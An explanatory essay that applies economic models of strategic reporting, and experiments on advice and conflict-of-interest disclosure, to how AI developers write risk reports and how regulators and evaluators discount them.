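# Strategic reporting when regulators discount developer risk assessments

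## The report, the overseer and the discount

AI developers test their own models for dangerous abilities and write up what they find. The regulators, government institutes and outside evaluators who read these reports know that a finding of high risk can force the developer to delay or drop a product, so they may not take its conclusions at face value. The developer knows that they may discount its conclusions, and can write with that in mind. Economists call this strategic reporting and have studied it for decades between banks and their supervisors and between sellers and buyers.

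### What a risk report contains

The most familiar kind of report is the system card (some companies call it a model card), which comes out with a new model and consists largely of test results. One from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes scores for how well the model exploits flaws in software such as the Firefox browser, and an update on the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions.

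Company-wide risk reports are newer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the company's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is voluntary. It covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only staff use. Under the policy, each report must present evidence of what the models can do, describe the safeguards, and assess the remaining risk. Anthropic must also discuss whether it believes its models have crossed certain thresholds.

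One example is the risk from automated research, which is that AI speeds up technical progress so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control. In February Anthropic wrote that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, did long software engineering tasks to a high standard but was far from able to automate research fully. The company's safeguards were to keep monitoring research ability and checking for dangerous goals, and it judged the risk "very low". Under the July 2026 version of the policy, models cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. In August the company judged that this had not happened, though with less confidence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased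 Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Not every report is public, and developers do not write all of them. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that governments, other developers and independent experts should all receive safety test results, but that only governments should receive details of training runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' claims, wrote its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

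### Why the developer knows more

The developer trained the model, chose the tests and ran them, and it can watch its own staff use the model every day. Outsiders usually have much less information. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often could only send the model questions and read its answers, without seeing its internal workings, and that they had days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

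A written report only partly closes the gap. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers often present the results of private tests with little documentation, and some modify public benchmarks significantly without clearly explaining the changes. Outsiders could hardly discover some other facts on their own. Anthropic's August report, for example, disclosed that its staff heavily used a model the company had not released, and that filters against bioweapons misuse had not run on a large body of contractor chats for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the number of chats affected. Researchers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thought the new reports valuable for transparency but noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that they still rest largely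 on self-reporting.

The size of the gap depends on how much access reviewers have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came about two weeks later, the evaluators also had extensive non-public data.

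### The game in order

Published game-theoretic models of AI oversight mostly study compliance or investment in safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, let a regulator set a minimum level of safety and ask how much companies then invest. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, have developers comply or defect while regulators are strict or lenient and users trust or don't. The nearest relative is probably *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), which adds commentators who investigate developers' claims. For the choice of what to write in a report, the parts have to come from the economics of communication. Put together, they make a game with four steps:

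1. The developer tests its model and forms a belief about the true risk, θ (theta).
2. It sends the overseer a reported risk, r.
3. The overseer turns r into an estimate of θ.
4. If the estimate reaches a threshold, τ (tau), restrictions or extra safeguards follow.

Higher numbers always mean more danger. Here θ is what the developer privately believes, which may be wrong, so a developer that reports an honest mistake is reporting truthfully in this sense.

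A friend who is late for dinner plays the same game. He expects to be 25 minutes late (θ) and texts "15" (r). The host has met him before, so she adds ten minutes of her own and expects him in 25. Those ten minutes are an additive correction, a. Had her estimate reached 30 minutes (τ), she would have ordered without him, which is what he wants to avoid. A host who thinks his texts carry little information might instead give them half weight, b = ½, so that ten more minutes in the text move her estimate by only five. In general

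estimate = a + b × r,

and a host who takes the text at face value has a = 0 and b = 1. The friend pays something for a false text, if only an awkward moment at the door. The misreporting cost, c, measures how fast his expected loss grows as the gap between r and θ widens.

His text was a case of deflation, with r below θ. People also do the opposite, inflation, as when someone who expects to be 25 minutes late texts "40" to get a warm welcome on arrival.

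If the friend always trims ten minutes from his estimate and the host always adds ten back, she ends up with the right time and nobody is fooled. Their habits form an equilibrium if neither would gain by changing alone. Separately, the host has commitment if she can keep to an announced rule even when she would rather break it. Suppose she has announced that she orders at 20 minutes, and the friend texts "22" from a taxi with good news to share. She would now rather wait, but with commitment she orders anyway. A regulator has commitment when the law stops it from reopening the rule after reading each report.

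The model fits AI only loosely in two ways. A developer's r is rarely a number. Anthropic's verdicts in February ranged from "very low" through "very low but not negligible" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", and treating those phrases as points on a line loses the caveats. The threshold is also often vague, and the developer frequently writes it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many of the thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable".

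### Forms of discount

A discount is any rule under which the overseer does not take r at face value. It is heuristic when the overseer sets it by rule of thumb, without working out how developers behave.

The host's ten minutes are a fixed correction. The clearest official example comes from outside AI. The UK Treasury, in its guidance on appraising public projects, has officials add a set percentage to promoters' cost estimates because promoters tend to be optimistic. For the capital cost of a standard civil engineering project, such as most new roads, officials start at 44% and come down as the promoters show that they have the risks in hand. (A fixed percentage becomes a fixed amount once costs are on a logarithmic scale.)

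When the overseer gives the report less weight, other evidence counts for more. Anthropic based its February judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* considered the survey alongside early results from a benchmark called MirrorCode and general impressions of what the model could do. The more such evidence counts, the less the estimate changes with r.

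An overseer can also leave its estimate unchanged and act sooner, by setting a safety margin before a threshold. Stelling and colleagues want margins in company thresholds because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. Anthropic's "early warning threshold" works this way, since it is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed this threshold.

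Outright disbelief means b = 0, so the overseer's estimate stays the same whatever the developer reports. Cases of this are hard to find among careful reviewers. The closest is METR's (2026) original review of the February section on automated research, which judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. That is milder than disbelief, since an evaluator can reject an argument and still learn something from it. METR followed with an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public text.

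The forms can lead to different decisions about the same message. In the table, the host would have guessed 20 minutes if she had received no text, and she normally orders when her estimate reaches 30 minutes.

| Discount | What the host does with the text | After "15" | After "25" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Believes it | 15, waits | 25, waits |
| Fixed correction | Adds 10 | 25, waits | 35, orders |
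| Reduced weight | Averages it with her own guess | 17.5, waits | 22.5, waits |
| Safety margin | Believes it, but orders at 20 | 15, waits | 25, orders |
| Outright disbelief | Keeps her own guess | 20, waits | 20, waits |

A ten-minute margin and a ten-minute correction always lead to the same decision, although the host who uses a margin has a lower estimate. Giving the text less weight, by contrast, raises her estimate when the text gives a lower figure than her own guess and lowers it when the text gives a higher one, so a distrustful host can end up less worried than a trusting one. An overseer that ignores developers' warnings as well as their reassurances has the same problem.

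### What a developer can fake and what it can only hide

How much a discount matters depends on the kind of statement the overseer discounts. Developers can misreport some things without penalty. "We believe the risk is low" is a judgement, and an outsider would struggle to show that the developer believed something else. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and in the game they have c = 0. A good deal of AI risk reporting is close to cheap talk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify.

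Other claims are hard to fake. A developer that invents a test score has to fabricate records and hope that its staff keep quiet. Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The developer may also be fined. All of this makes c positive, and the effect is strongest for specific claims, because a colleague can contradict a number more easily than a general impression.

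A developer can withhold some kinds of evidence, such as authentic test logs or direct access to the model, but cannot fake them. With such evidence, a sceptical reader has surprising power, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 for sellers who know the quality of their goods better than buyers do.

Suppose five developers have true risks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each can prove its own figure with its logs, and each wants the overseer's estimate of its risk to be as low as possible. The overseer knows the five figures but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, its best estimate for each is the average, 30. The developers at 10 and 20 can get lower estimates by publishing their logs, so they do. The average among the silent developers is now 40, so the developer at 30 publishes too. That leaves 40 and 50, with an average of 45, so the developer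 at 40 publishes. Only the developer at 50 is still silent, so the overseer can infer its risk as well. Economists call this process unravelling. The overseer learns which developer has which risk without audits or fines, as long as it assumes the worst about any developer that stays silent.

The argument fails if the overseer cannot be sure that the logs exist, as the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose each of the five developers has only an even chance of having run the test, and no way to prove that it didn't. A silent developer may then simply have no logs to report. The developers at 40 and 50 therefore keep quiet even when they have logs. The overseer's estimate after silence settles at about 34, so both look safer than they are.

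Redactions made for legitimate reasons do similar damage. Anthropic's policy allows them to protect trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy, and to meet legal duties, so a redacted passage may not contain bad news. The company does undertake to disclose that each redaction exists, so the overseer at least knows where something is missing. Selective reporting is harder to spot, because a developer can run a test twenty times and publish only the most reassuring run, and the log will still be genuine. Charnock and colleagues argue that stable outside access to a model guards against this, because evaluators can repeat the runs.

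Finally, the reader has to be sceptical. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it." The overseer in Grossman's and Milgrom's models presumes that they are. A developer has less reason to publish its worst results if it expects readers to presume it isn't hiding them.

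## How a fixed discount changes what a developer reports

A rule of thumb usually stays in place for a while. UK officials who mark up the cost of a new road start from a published percentage, which the road's promoters can look up before they write their estimate. An AI developer could similarly learn an overseer's habits by reading its past reviews.

Suppose the overseer always sets its estimate at a + b × r, where r is the risk the developer reports, and the developer knows both a and b. The overseer keeps this rule however developers respond, unlike one that revises its discount as it learns how biased the reports are. The developer then only has to work out which r suits it best.

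The effect of a fixed discount on a developer's report depends partly on how much the developer loses by misreporting. Let this loss be (c/2)(r − θ)², where r is the reported risk and θ is the true risk. A gap of 2 between them then causes four times the loss of a gap of 1, and as the gap widens, the loss grows at a rate of c times the gap. A developer therefore loses almost nothing by shading a report slightly. This seems about right for risk reports, since a developer can pick a slightly milder adjective without anyone objecting, though the exact square is used only for convenience.

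The rest depends on what the developer wants from the overseer's estimate.

### A developer that always wants a lower estimate

Suppose each extra unit of estimated risk costs the developer an amount w, perhaps because the safeguards it must buy get steadily more expensive. Its payoff is

−w × (a + b × r) − (c/2)(r − θ)².

Take a developer that already reports less than its true risk and is thinking of shaving off a little more. Each unit off the report lowers the estimate by b, which is worth wb. It also adds c × (θ − r) to the cost of misreporting. The developer keeps shaving until the gain and the added cost are equal, which gives

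r = θ − wb/c.

With w = 2, c = 1 and b = 1, the developer reports a risk 2 lower than the true risk, so it reports a true risk of 7 as 5.

The additive correction, a, does not affect the developer's report. If the overseer adds 2, the developer reports 5 and the estimate is 7, which is correct. If the overseer adds 4, the developer still reports 5 and the estimate is 9, which is 2 too high. The developer would like to undo the correction, but lowering its report by another unit would bring only the same benefit as before, which was already too small to justify doing so.

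The developer deflates its report more when the weight is higher. At b = ½, it gains half as much from each unit it leaves out, so it reports 6 instead of 5. This is slightly awkward for percentage mark-ups like the Treasury's, because adding 44% to a figure gives it a weight of 1.44. A promoter who cares about the estimate in pounds therefore gains more from each pound left out of the report than it would if officials took the report at face value.

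The argument here depends on c being greater than zero. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) raise the obvious objection to the idea that people shade their advice more when they expect a discount, which is that if more bias pays, they should already have been as biased as possible. In the model, they would have been if c were zero, because wb/c would have no limit. An adviser can respond to a discount by holding back less only if they were holding back to begin with.

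The result also relies on w staying the same at every level of estimated risk. If a moderate estimate brings paperwork and a high one brings a ban, each unit of estimated risk harms the developer more than the last. A correction then raises the estimate to a level where each further unit does more harm, so the developer deflates its report more. If the harm levels off instead, because the model is already under every available restriction, a correction makes the developer deflate less.

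A developer can weaken a fixed correction by anticipating it, but it can't make the correction backfire in any of these cases as long as c stays the same. Suppose the overseer adds 3. To produce any given estimate, the developer must now report 3 less than before, and each further step from the truth hurts it more than the last. So it settles for an estimate at least as high as the one it would have had without the correction.

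### A developer that wants a particular estimate

A developer may not want the lowest estimate it can get. If the government thinks a dangerous model is harmless, it won't help to guard the model against theft, and the developer will look dishonest after an accident. Suppose it would like an estimate of θ − d, which is d below the truth, and loses more the further the overseer's figure is from that target in either direction. Its total loss is

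(w/2)(estimate − θ + d)² + (c/2)(r − θ)².

Start with an overseer that adds a and otherwise gives the report full weight, so that the estimate is a + r. Lowering the report slightly brings the estimate closer to the target, which is worth w times the distance still to go. It costs c times the gap between report and truth. Setting w(a + r − θ + d) equal to c(θ − r) and solving for r gives

r = θ − w(a + d)/(c + w).

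The developer would like to lower the overseer's figure by a + d, but it lowers it by only w/(c + w) of that amount. With w = 3 and c = 1, that share is three quarters, so if the overseer adds 4, the developer takes off 3 of it and the estimate rises by only 1.

Even a developer that wants the overseer to have exactly the right number (d = 0) deflates its report. If the true risk is 7 and the overseer adds a correction of 4, an honest report would lead the overseer to an estimate of 11. The developer instead reports 4, and the overseer arrives at 8.

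This makes deflation hard to interpret. An overseer that later learns the true risk was 7 will see that the developer reported 4 and probably conclude that it was right to be suspicious. But without the correction, this developer would have reported 7.

An overseer can discount the report by giving it less weight and giving the rest to a prior mean, μ (mu), which is what it would have guessed without any report. Its estimate is then (1 − b)μ + b × r, which is still a fixed rule of the form a + b × r, with a equal to (1 − b)μ. If μ = 5 and b = ½, a developer with a true risk of 7 who reports 7 gets an estimate of 6, and has to report 9 to get an estimate of 7. A developer with a true risk of 3 has to report 1, because reporting 3 would produce an estimate of 4.

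Those are the best reports when c is close to zero. For any c, the same balancing of gains and costs with d = 0 gives

r − μ = (θ − μ)(c + wb)/(c + wb²).

The fraction is greater than 1 whenever b lies between 0 and 1, so the developer exaggerates how far its risk is from the overseer's prior guess. It overstates risks above the mean and understates those below it. If c = w in the example, the fraction is 1.2. The developer at 7 reports 7.4 and ends up with an estimate of 6.2, and the developer at 3 reports 2.6 and ends up with 3.8.

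As trust in the report (b) falls, the exaggeration first grows and then shrinks. With c = w, it peaks at roughly 21% when b is about 0.41. As b approaches zero, the overseer gives the report almost no weight, so exaggerating has almost no effect.

Giving reports less weight therefore leads a developer that always wants a lower risk estimate to understate its risk by less, but it gives a developer that wants to be believed a reason to distort a report that would otherwise have been true. Choosing the right weight is harder, because the overseer must also consider how much it learns from the reports.

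Most real developers presumably lie between these types, wanting the overseer's estimate to be slightly below the true risk. With d above zero, a developer inflates only if its true risk exceeds μ by more than d/(1 − b). For d = 1, with μ and b as before, the threshold is a true risk of 7. A developer with a true risk of 9 wants an estimate of 8, but an honest report would produce 7, so it inflates. A developer with a true risk of 6 wants an estimate of 5, but an honest report would produce 5.5, so it deflates. A heavy discount could therefore produce inflated reports, but mainly from developers with alarming findings that they want the overseer to take seriously.

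Experiments on advice give a rough idea of how low b might be in practice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets on people who revised an estimate after receiving advice. On average, people moved 37% of the way towards the advice when they had no particular reason to rate the adviser highly or poorly, 32% when the adviser seemed to be of low quality, and 48% when the adviser seemed to be of high quality. Suppose an adviser faced a weight of 37%, wanted the other person to adopt their real estimate, and faced no consequences for misreporting. They would report a figure 2.7 times as far from the other person's first guess as their real estimate was. This assumes the adviser knows the first guess, and the people in these experiments weren't regulators.

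The closest test of whether well-meaning people distort their reports in this way is *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025). In its game, the right action is 1, 2 or 3. A sender who knows the right action, and who earns more when the receiver does well, recommends one to the receiver. The receiver thinks 1 is most likely to be right, and knows that the recommendation may instead come from a computer that always recommends 3. Most receivers therefore followed a recommendation of 2 but ignored a recommendation of 3. When the right action is 3, a sender helps most by recommending 2, which at least gets the receiver closer.

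In the first round, 63% of senders told the truth and only 21% adapted to the receivers' wariness. After twenty rounds, with feedback after each, 45% adapted. When Ballyk let senders choose a recommendation for a receiver they knew would reject a 3, 78% adapted, so most of the truth-tellers had failed to think about how the receiver would react and weren't acting on principle. Just asking senders to predict the receiver's behaviour also made many more of them adapt.

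A company that goes over a risk report line by line with its lawyers is likely to think about its readers, so it probably behaves more like the 78%. Ballyk's senders did best by understating an unusual answer, while the developer at 7 did best by overstating one. The discount explains the difference, because a more extreme figure can further shift the estimate of an overseer that averages every report with its own guess, whereas Ballyk's receivers disregarded the extreme message. If an overseer treats grave warnings as hype, a worried developer may do better with a moderate one.

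### A developer that only cares about the threshold

Many rules take effect only when estimated risk reaches a threshold. Suppose the developer gains G if the overseer's estimate stays below the threshold τ, and otherwise doesn't care what the estimate is. If the overseer adds a correction of a to the report, the estimate stays below τ as long as the report stays below τ − a, so the correction lowers the threshold for reports by a.

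A developer whose true risk θ is below τ − a can report it truthfully and pass. One with a higher risk must report just under τ − a to pass, at a cost of (c/2)(θ − τ + a)². It does so if this cost is less than G, which means its true risk is less than √(2G/c) above τ − a. Developers with risks further above τ − a report truthfully, because a report low enough to pass would cost them more than G.

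If τ = 10, G = 2 and c = 1, a developer will shade its report by up to √4 = 2. The table compares an overseer that adds nothing to the report with one that adds 2.

| True risk | Report, no correction | Outcome | Report, correction of 2 | Overseer's estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Passes | 7 | 9 | Passes |
| 9 | Just under 10 if needed, so 9 | Passes | Just under 8 | Just under 10 | Passes |
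| 11 | Just under 10 | Passes | 11 | 13 | Restricted |
| 13 | 13 | Restricted | 13 | 15 | Restricted |

With the correction, exactly the developers whose true risk is below 10 pass, as the overseer intended. It achieves this by changing which developers lie. Those between 10 and 12, who would otherwise understate their risk, report it truthfully, while those between 8 and 10, who would otherwise tell the truth, all report 8.

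The overseer makes the right decisions, but with worse information. It overestimates the developers at 7 and 11 by 2 each because it corrects their reports even though they are truthful. It also can't tell a developer at 8.1 from one at 9.9, since both send the same report. Economists call this pooling, and it would matter if the overseer also used the reports to decide which models to watch most closely. A safety margin of 2 has the same effect on reports because it also sets the cutoff at 8.

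The overseer has to know G and c to choose the right correction. Suppose a launch is worth 8 to some developers and 2 to others. The first group will understate their risk by up to 4, so under a correction of 2 they pass with true risks of up to 12. A correction of 4 would lower that limit to 10, but it would also restrict developers in the second group with true risks between 8 and 10. If developers lose almost nothing by reporting falsely, √(2G/c) becomes very large and every developer passes whatever the correction.

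Giving the report less weight can let riskier developers pass. If the overseer expects a risk of μ = 5 before reading the report, and b = ½, its estimate reaches the limit of 10 only when the developer reports 15, so even a developer that truthfully reports 12 passes. If the overseer had expected a risk of 12 instead, a report of 8 would have been enough to reach the limit.

### The coin-jar experiments

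In the best-known experiments on this subject, people guess how much money is in a jar. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tests whether it helps to tell people that their adviser has a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the fullest account.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote down a guess. Estimators always earned more for accuracy, and in one group so did advisers. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value, up to $5.50 for an overestimate of more than $5. In one of those two groups, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the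 estimator how the adviser was paid.

Advisers also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The private estimate therefore measures θ directly, and the suggestion corresponds to r. These advisers want a high figure, whereas a developer usually wants a low one, so all the directions in the model are reversed.

| Average | Interests aligned | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
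|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict to estimators made advisers exaggerate more, by $7.10 on average compared with $3.32 without disclosure. Estimators discounted the advice more after the warning, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They made larger errors and earned less, although the difference in pay was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.052). Their average guess also rose, but the increase could easily be due to chance.

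The jars were worth $18.16 on average and nearly everyone guessed too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved estimators closer to the truth by accident, which makes the result harder to interpret. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran another experiment, with 261 people, using something people judge better, the sale prices of four houses near the university. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The average suggestion was about $204,000 when interests were aligned, $236,138 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,394 with a disclosed one. Estimators' guesses in the two conflicted groups averaged $221,209 and $229,605, a difference that again could be due to chance. Estimators earned over a third less with disclosure, a statistically significant difference. The experiment later appeared in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore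 (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

### Why estimators take off too little

Overseers in the model know exactly what their rule does, but the estimators mostly discounted too little. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to guess close to a number one has just seen. Cain also describes a test in which 112 students answered questions about facts such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students got a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings made no detectable difference, and answers still followed the figures.

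Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin-jar study online, using the average suggestions from the original. The estimators' typical error, measured against what unbiased advisers thought the jars were worth, was $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with undisclosed biased advice and $6.49 with disclosed biased advice, which was more heavily biased. So the students in the original study weren't the only estimators who failed to correct for the bias.

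Knowing about an adviser's conflict of interest can even make people more likely to follow the advice. In experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues summarise, advisers could earn a prize by steering people to the worse of two lotteries. Among people given this bad advice, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did when the adviser had disclosed it. Those told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward rejecting it, since that would imply the adviser was corrupt. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, calls this the burden of disclosure. People complied far less when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when they could decide in private. A regulator that decides on paper probably feels little of this pressure. Outside evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill for their next round of access may feel more of it.

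Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave biased advice less weight when they also had unbiased advice, but only if they saw both at once and knew which was which, and the biased advice was clearly biased. AI overseers can sometimes arrange this, for example by reading an outside evaluator's report alongside the developer's. They also have more practice than the students in the jar experiment. Cain expects disclosure to work better for experienced repeat players, including managers in government agencies, because they are more likely to know how much to discount what they are told.

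### Why advisers exaggerated more

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and raised their figures to make up for it. Cain compares this to "yelling even louder" when the audience covers its ears. The second explanation, moral licensing, is that advisers may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. In the model, an adviser who offsets a discount is responding to a higher a, while moral licensing corresponds to a lower c, the cost of a false report.

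The payments in the coin-jar experiment allow a rough test. Advisers' pay rose with the guess, in ever smaller steps, until the guess was more than $5 too high. This is close to the squared loss of a developer with a particular target, with d = 5 and the direction reversed. Without disclosure, the average guess was $3.35 below the average suggestion, and advisers exaggerated by $3.32, about 40% of a + d. With disclosure, the discount grew to $6.02 and advisers exaggerated by $7.10, compared with the $4.40 or so they would have added at the same share of a + d.

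On these numbers, offsetting explains about $1 of the nearly $4 increase. It could explain the whole increase only if advisers had expected estimators to take off about $13, more than twice the actual discount. Moral licence could explain the whole increase if disclosure cut the misreporting cost by almost two thirds. The calculation is crude because it treats all advisers as alike and the averages are noisy, but it suggests that the discount wasn't the main cause.

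The house-price results fit offsetting less well. The advisers' pay rose in increasingly large steps, up to a maximum at $50,000 above the true price. Once estimators began to discount, an adviser aiming for less than the maximum would gain less from each extra dollar of exaggeration, and so should have exaggerated less. Only an adviser aiming for the maximum had a reason to exaggerate more. Yet the average exaggeration rose from $31,351 to $51,562.

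Two further studies in the 2011 paper examined the explanations separately. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they thought estimators would dismiss an obvious exaggeration. A fixed rule of the form a + b × r gives a developer no such reason to hold back, because it gives an absurd report the same weight as a plausible one. The evidence for moral licence was stronger. People judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure.

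Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found a still larger effect with a different task. Advisers knew how many of 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only nine. Advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was too high by at least 100. They overstated the number by 29 on average without disclosure and by 92 with it, and the guesses went from 14 too high to 100 too high. If advisers correctly foresee a discount and mind lying as much as before, the discount can't lead to a higher guess. So something else must have changed in this experiment, either the advisers' conscience or how sceptical they expected people to be.

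*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) found neither effect. Deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. When asked, the advisers didn't expect disclosure to change people's reactions much, and they found deception no more acceptable when their interests were disclosed.

The experiments may apply only partly to AI, because disclosure told the estimators about a conflict they might not have suspected, whereas everyone already knows that an AI developer has an interest in a low estimate. Whatever licence that knowledge gives developers to shade their reports is presumably in place before the overseer sets its discount. Raising the discount would then affect reports mostly through offsetting, which appears to be the weaker effect. But a discount could add to the licence if it became so routine that a developer's staff came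 to regard shading the report as normal.

### When disclosure does less harm, or some good

Advisers in the original experiments had little to lose, because the estimators had to write down a guess and had almost nothing else to go on. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) let investors refuse to invest. Its 202 students played as advisers and investors, and an adviser earned a bonus only if the investor put money in. Unbiased advice would have been 38, on a scale from 1 to 100. The advice missed that figure by 20 on average without disclosure and by 15 with it. This difference could be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the coin-jar result. When advisers' pay was disclosed, 22% of investors refused to invest, compared with none when it was secret.

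Church and Kuang also let some investors pay a small fee to have an adviser fined for bad advice. When the adviser's conflict of interest was disclosed, this threat brought the average bias down to 10, even though only 15% of the investors used the option. It had no effect without disclosure, because investors who didn't know about the conflict had no reason to suspect the adviser. In the model's terms, the threat raised c. It protected investors much more than their own scepticism did, since they adjusted the advice by only 3 to 8 points on average, far less than the bias in most groups.

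Experiments on repeated play have produced conflicting results. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the coin-jar result, but found that it faded or reversed once participants had experience and reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, let clients rate their advisers and choose between them. The advisers didn't favour the jar that earned them a bonus when there was no disclosure, but overstated its value by about 52 cents when there was. The bonus was small compared with what they earned from being chosen, so the ratings may have easily prevented bias until disclosure weakened their effect.

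Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more favourable results, arguing that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine, their main concern, much of the bias is unintentional, and a doctor who sincerely believes in a treatment isn't lying. The same could be true of an AI developer that believes in its own safeguards. In the model, such a developer truthfully reports a θ that is too low. Raising c would not fix this, but an additive correction still could.

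In the most encouraging experiment, Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dot task but let advisers avoid the conflict of interest by choosing pay for an accurate guess over pay for a high one. 63% chose pay for a high guess when their choice would stay secret, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it, and the average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8. Those who chose pay for accuracy earned less, and most gave ethical reasons for their choice. An AI developer will always have an interest in its own products, but it can hand part of the risk assessment to people who don't share that interest, as the four companies in METR's risk report did.

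## What happens when both sides expect the bias

An overseer that reviews old reports will eventually notice that they understated the risk. It can then replace its rule of thumb with a correction equal to the average understatement. But developers respond to the new correction, so the average changes and the overseer has to revise the correction again.

### The spiral and where it stops

Suppose a developer wants the overseer's estimate to be d below its true risk, but also loses by misreporting. If the overseer adds a correction of a to the reported risk, the developer's best choice is to understate its risk by w(a + d)/(c + w), where w is how much it minds missing its target and c is how much it minds making a false report. Let w = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

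In the first round, the overseer takes reports at face value, and the developer understates its risk by 1/1.5, or 0.67. The overseer learns this and starts adding 0.67 to the reported risk. The developer now wants to undo the correction as well as reach its target, so it understates its risk by 1.67/1.5, or 1.11. The overseer raises its correction to 1.11, and so on.

| Round | Overseer adds | Developer takes off | Estimate is too low by |
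|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.41 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.97 | 0.02 |

Each round closes a third of the remaining distance to 2, where the understatement equals the correction and neither side has a reason to change. In general, the process settles at wd/c.

The overseer's estimate is then correct, but the developer still loses 1 from misreporting and 0.5 from missing its target. If it had told the truth and the overseer had believed it, it would have lost only the 0.5. A single developer can't achieve this just by reporting honestly, because an overseer that still adds 2 to its report will overestimate its risk by 2, and the developer will lose 4.5.

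Real overseers probably face a mixture of honest and strategic developers. Suppose half of all developers always tell the truth, and the overseer can't tell which half. The others end up understating their risk by 1, so the overseer adds the average understatement, 0.5, to every report. Its estimates are then right on average, but 0.5 too high for each honest developer and 0.5 too low for each of the others.

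### When no spiral starts

A developer that always wants a lower estimate doesn't set off a spiral, because the overseer's correction doesn't change what it reports. If the developer subtracts 2 from its estimate, the overseer learns this after one round, adds 2 back, and is right from then on.

Once the overseer has learned the bias, its estimate is accurate, so the understatement depends on how much a developer would gain by pushing an accurate estimate slightly lower. Per unit, that gain is w for the developer that always wants a lower estimate and w × d for the one with a target. In both cases, the understatement equals the gain divided by c.

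If the developer wants the overseer to have the right number (d = 0), the overseer's unjustified correction shrinks over time. Suppose w = 3 and c = 1, and the overseer starts by adding 4 to the developer's reports. The developer subtracts 3 to compensate. The overseer then lowers its correction to 3, and the developer subtracts 2.25. The correction keeps shrinking by a quarter each round, toward zero.

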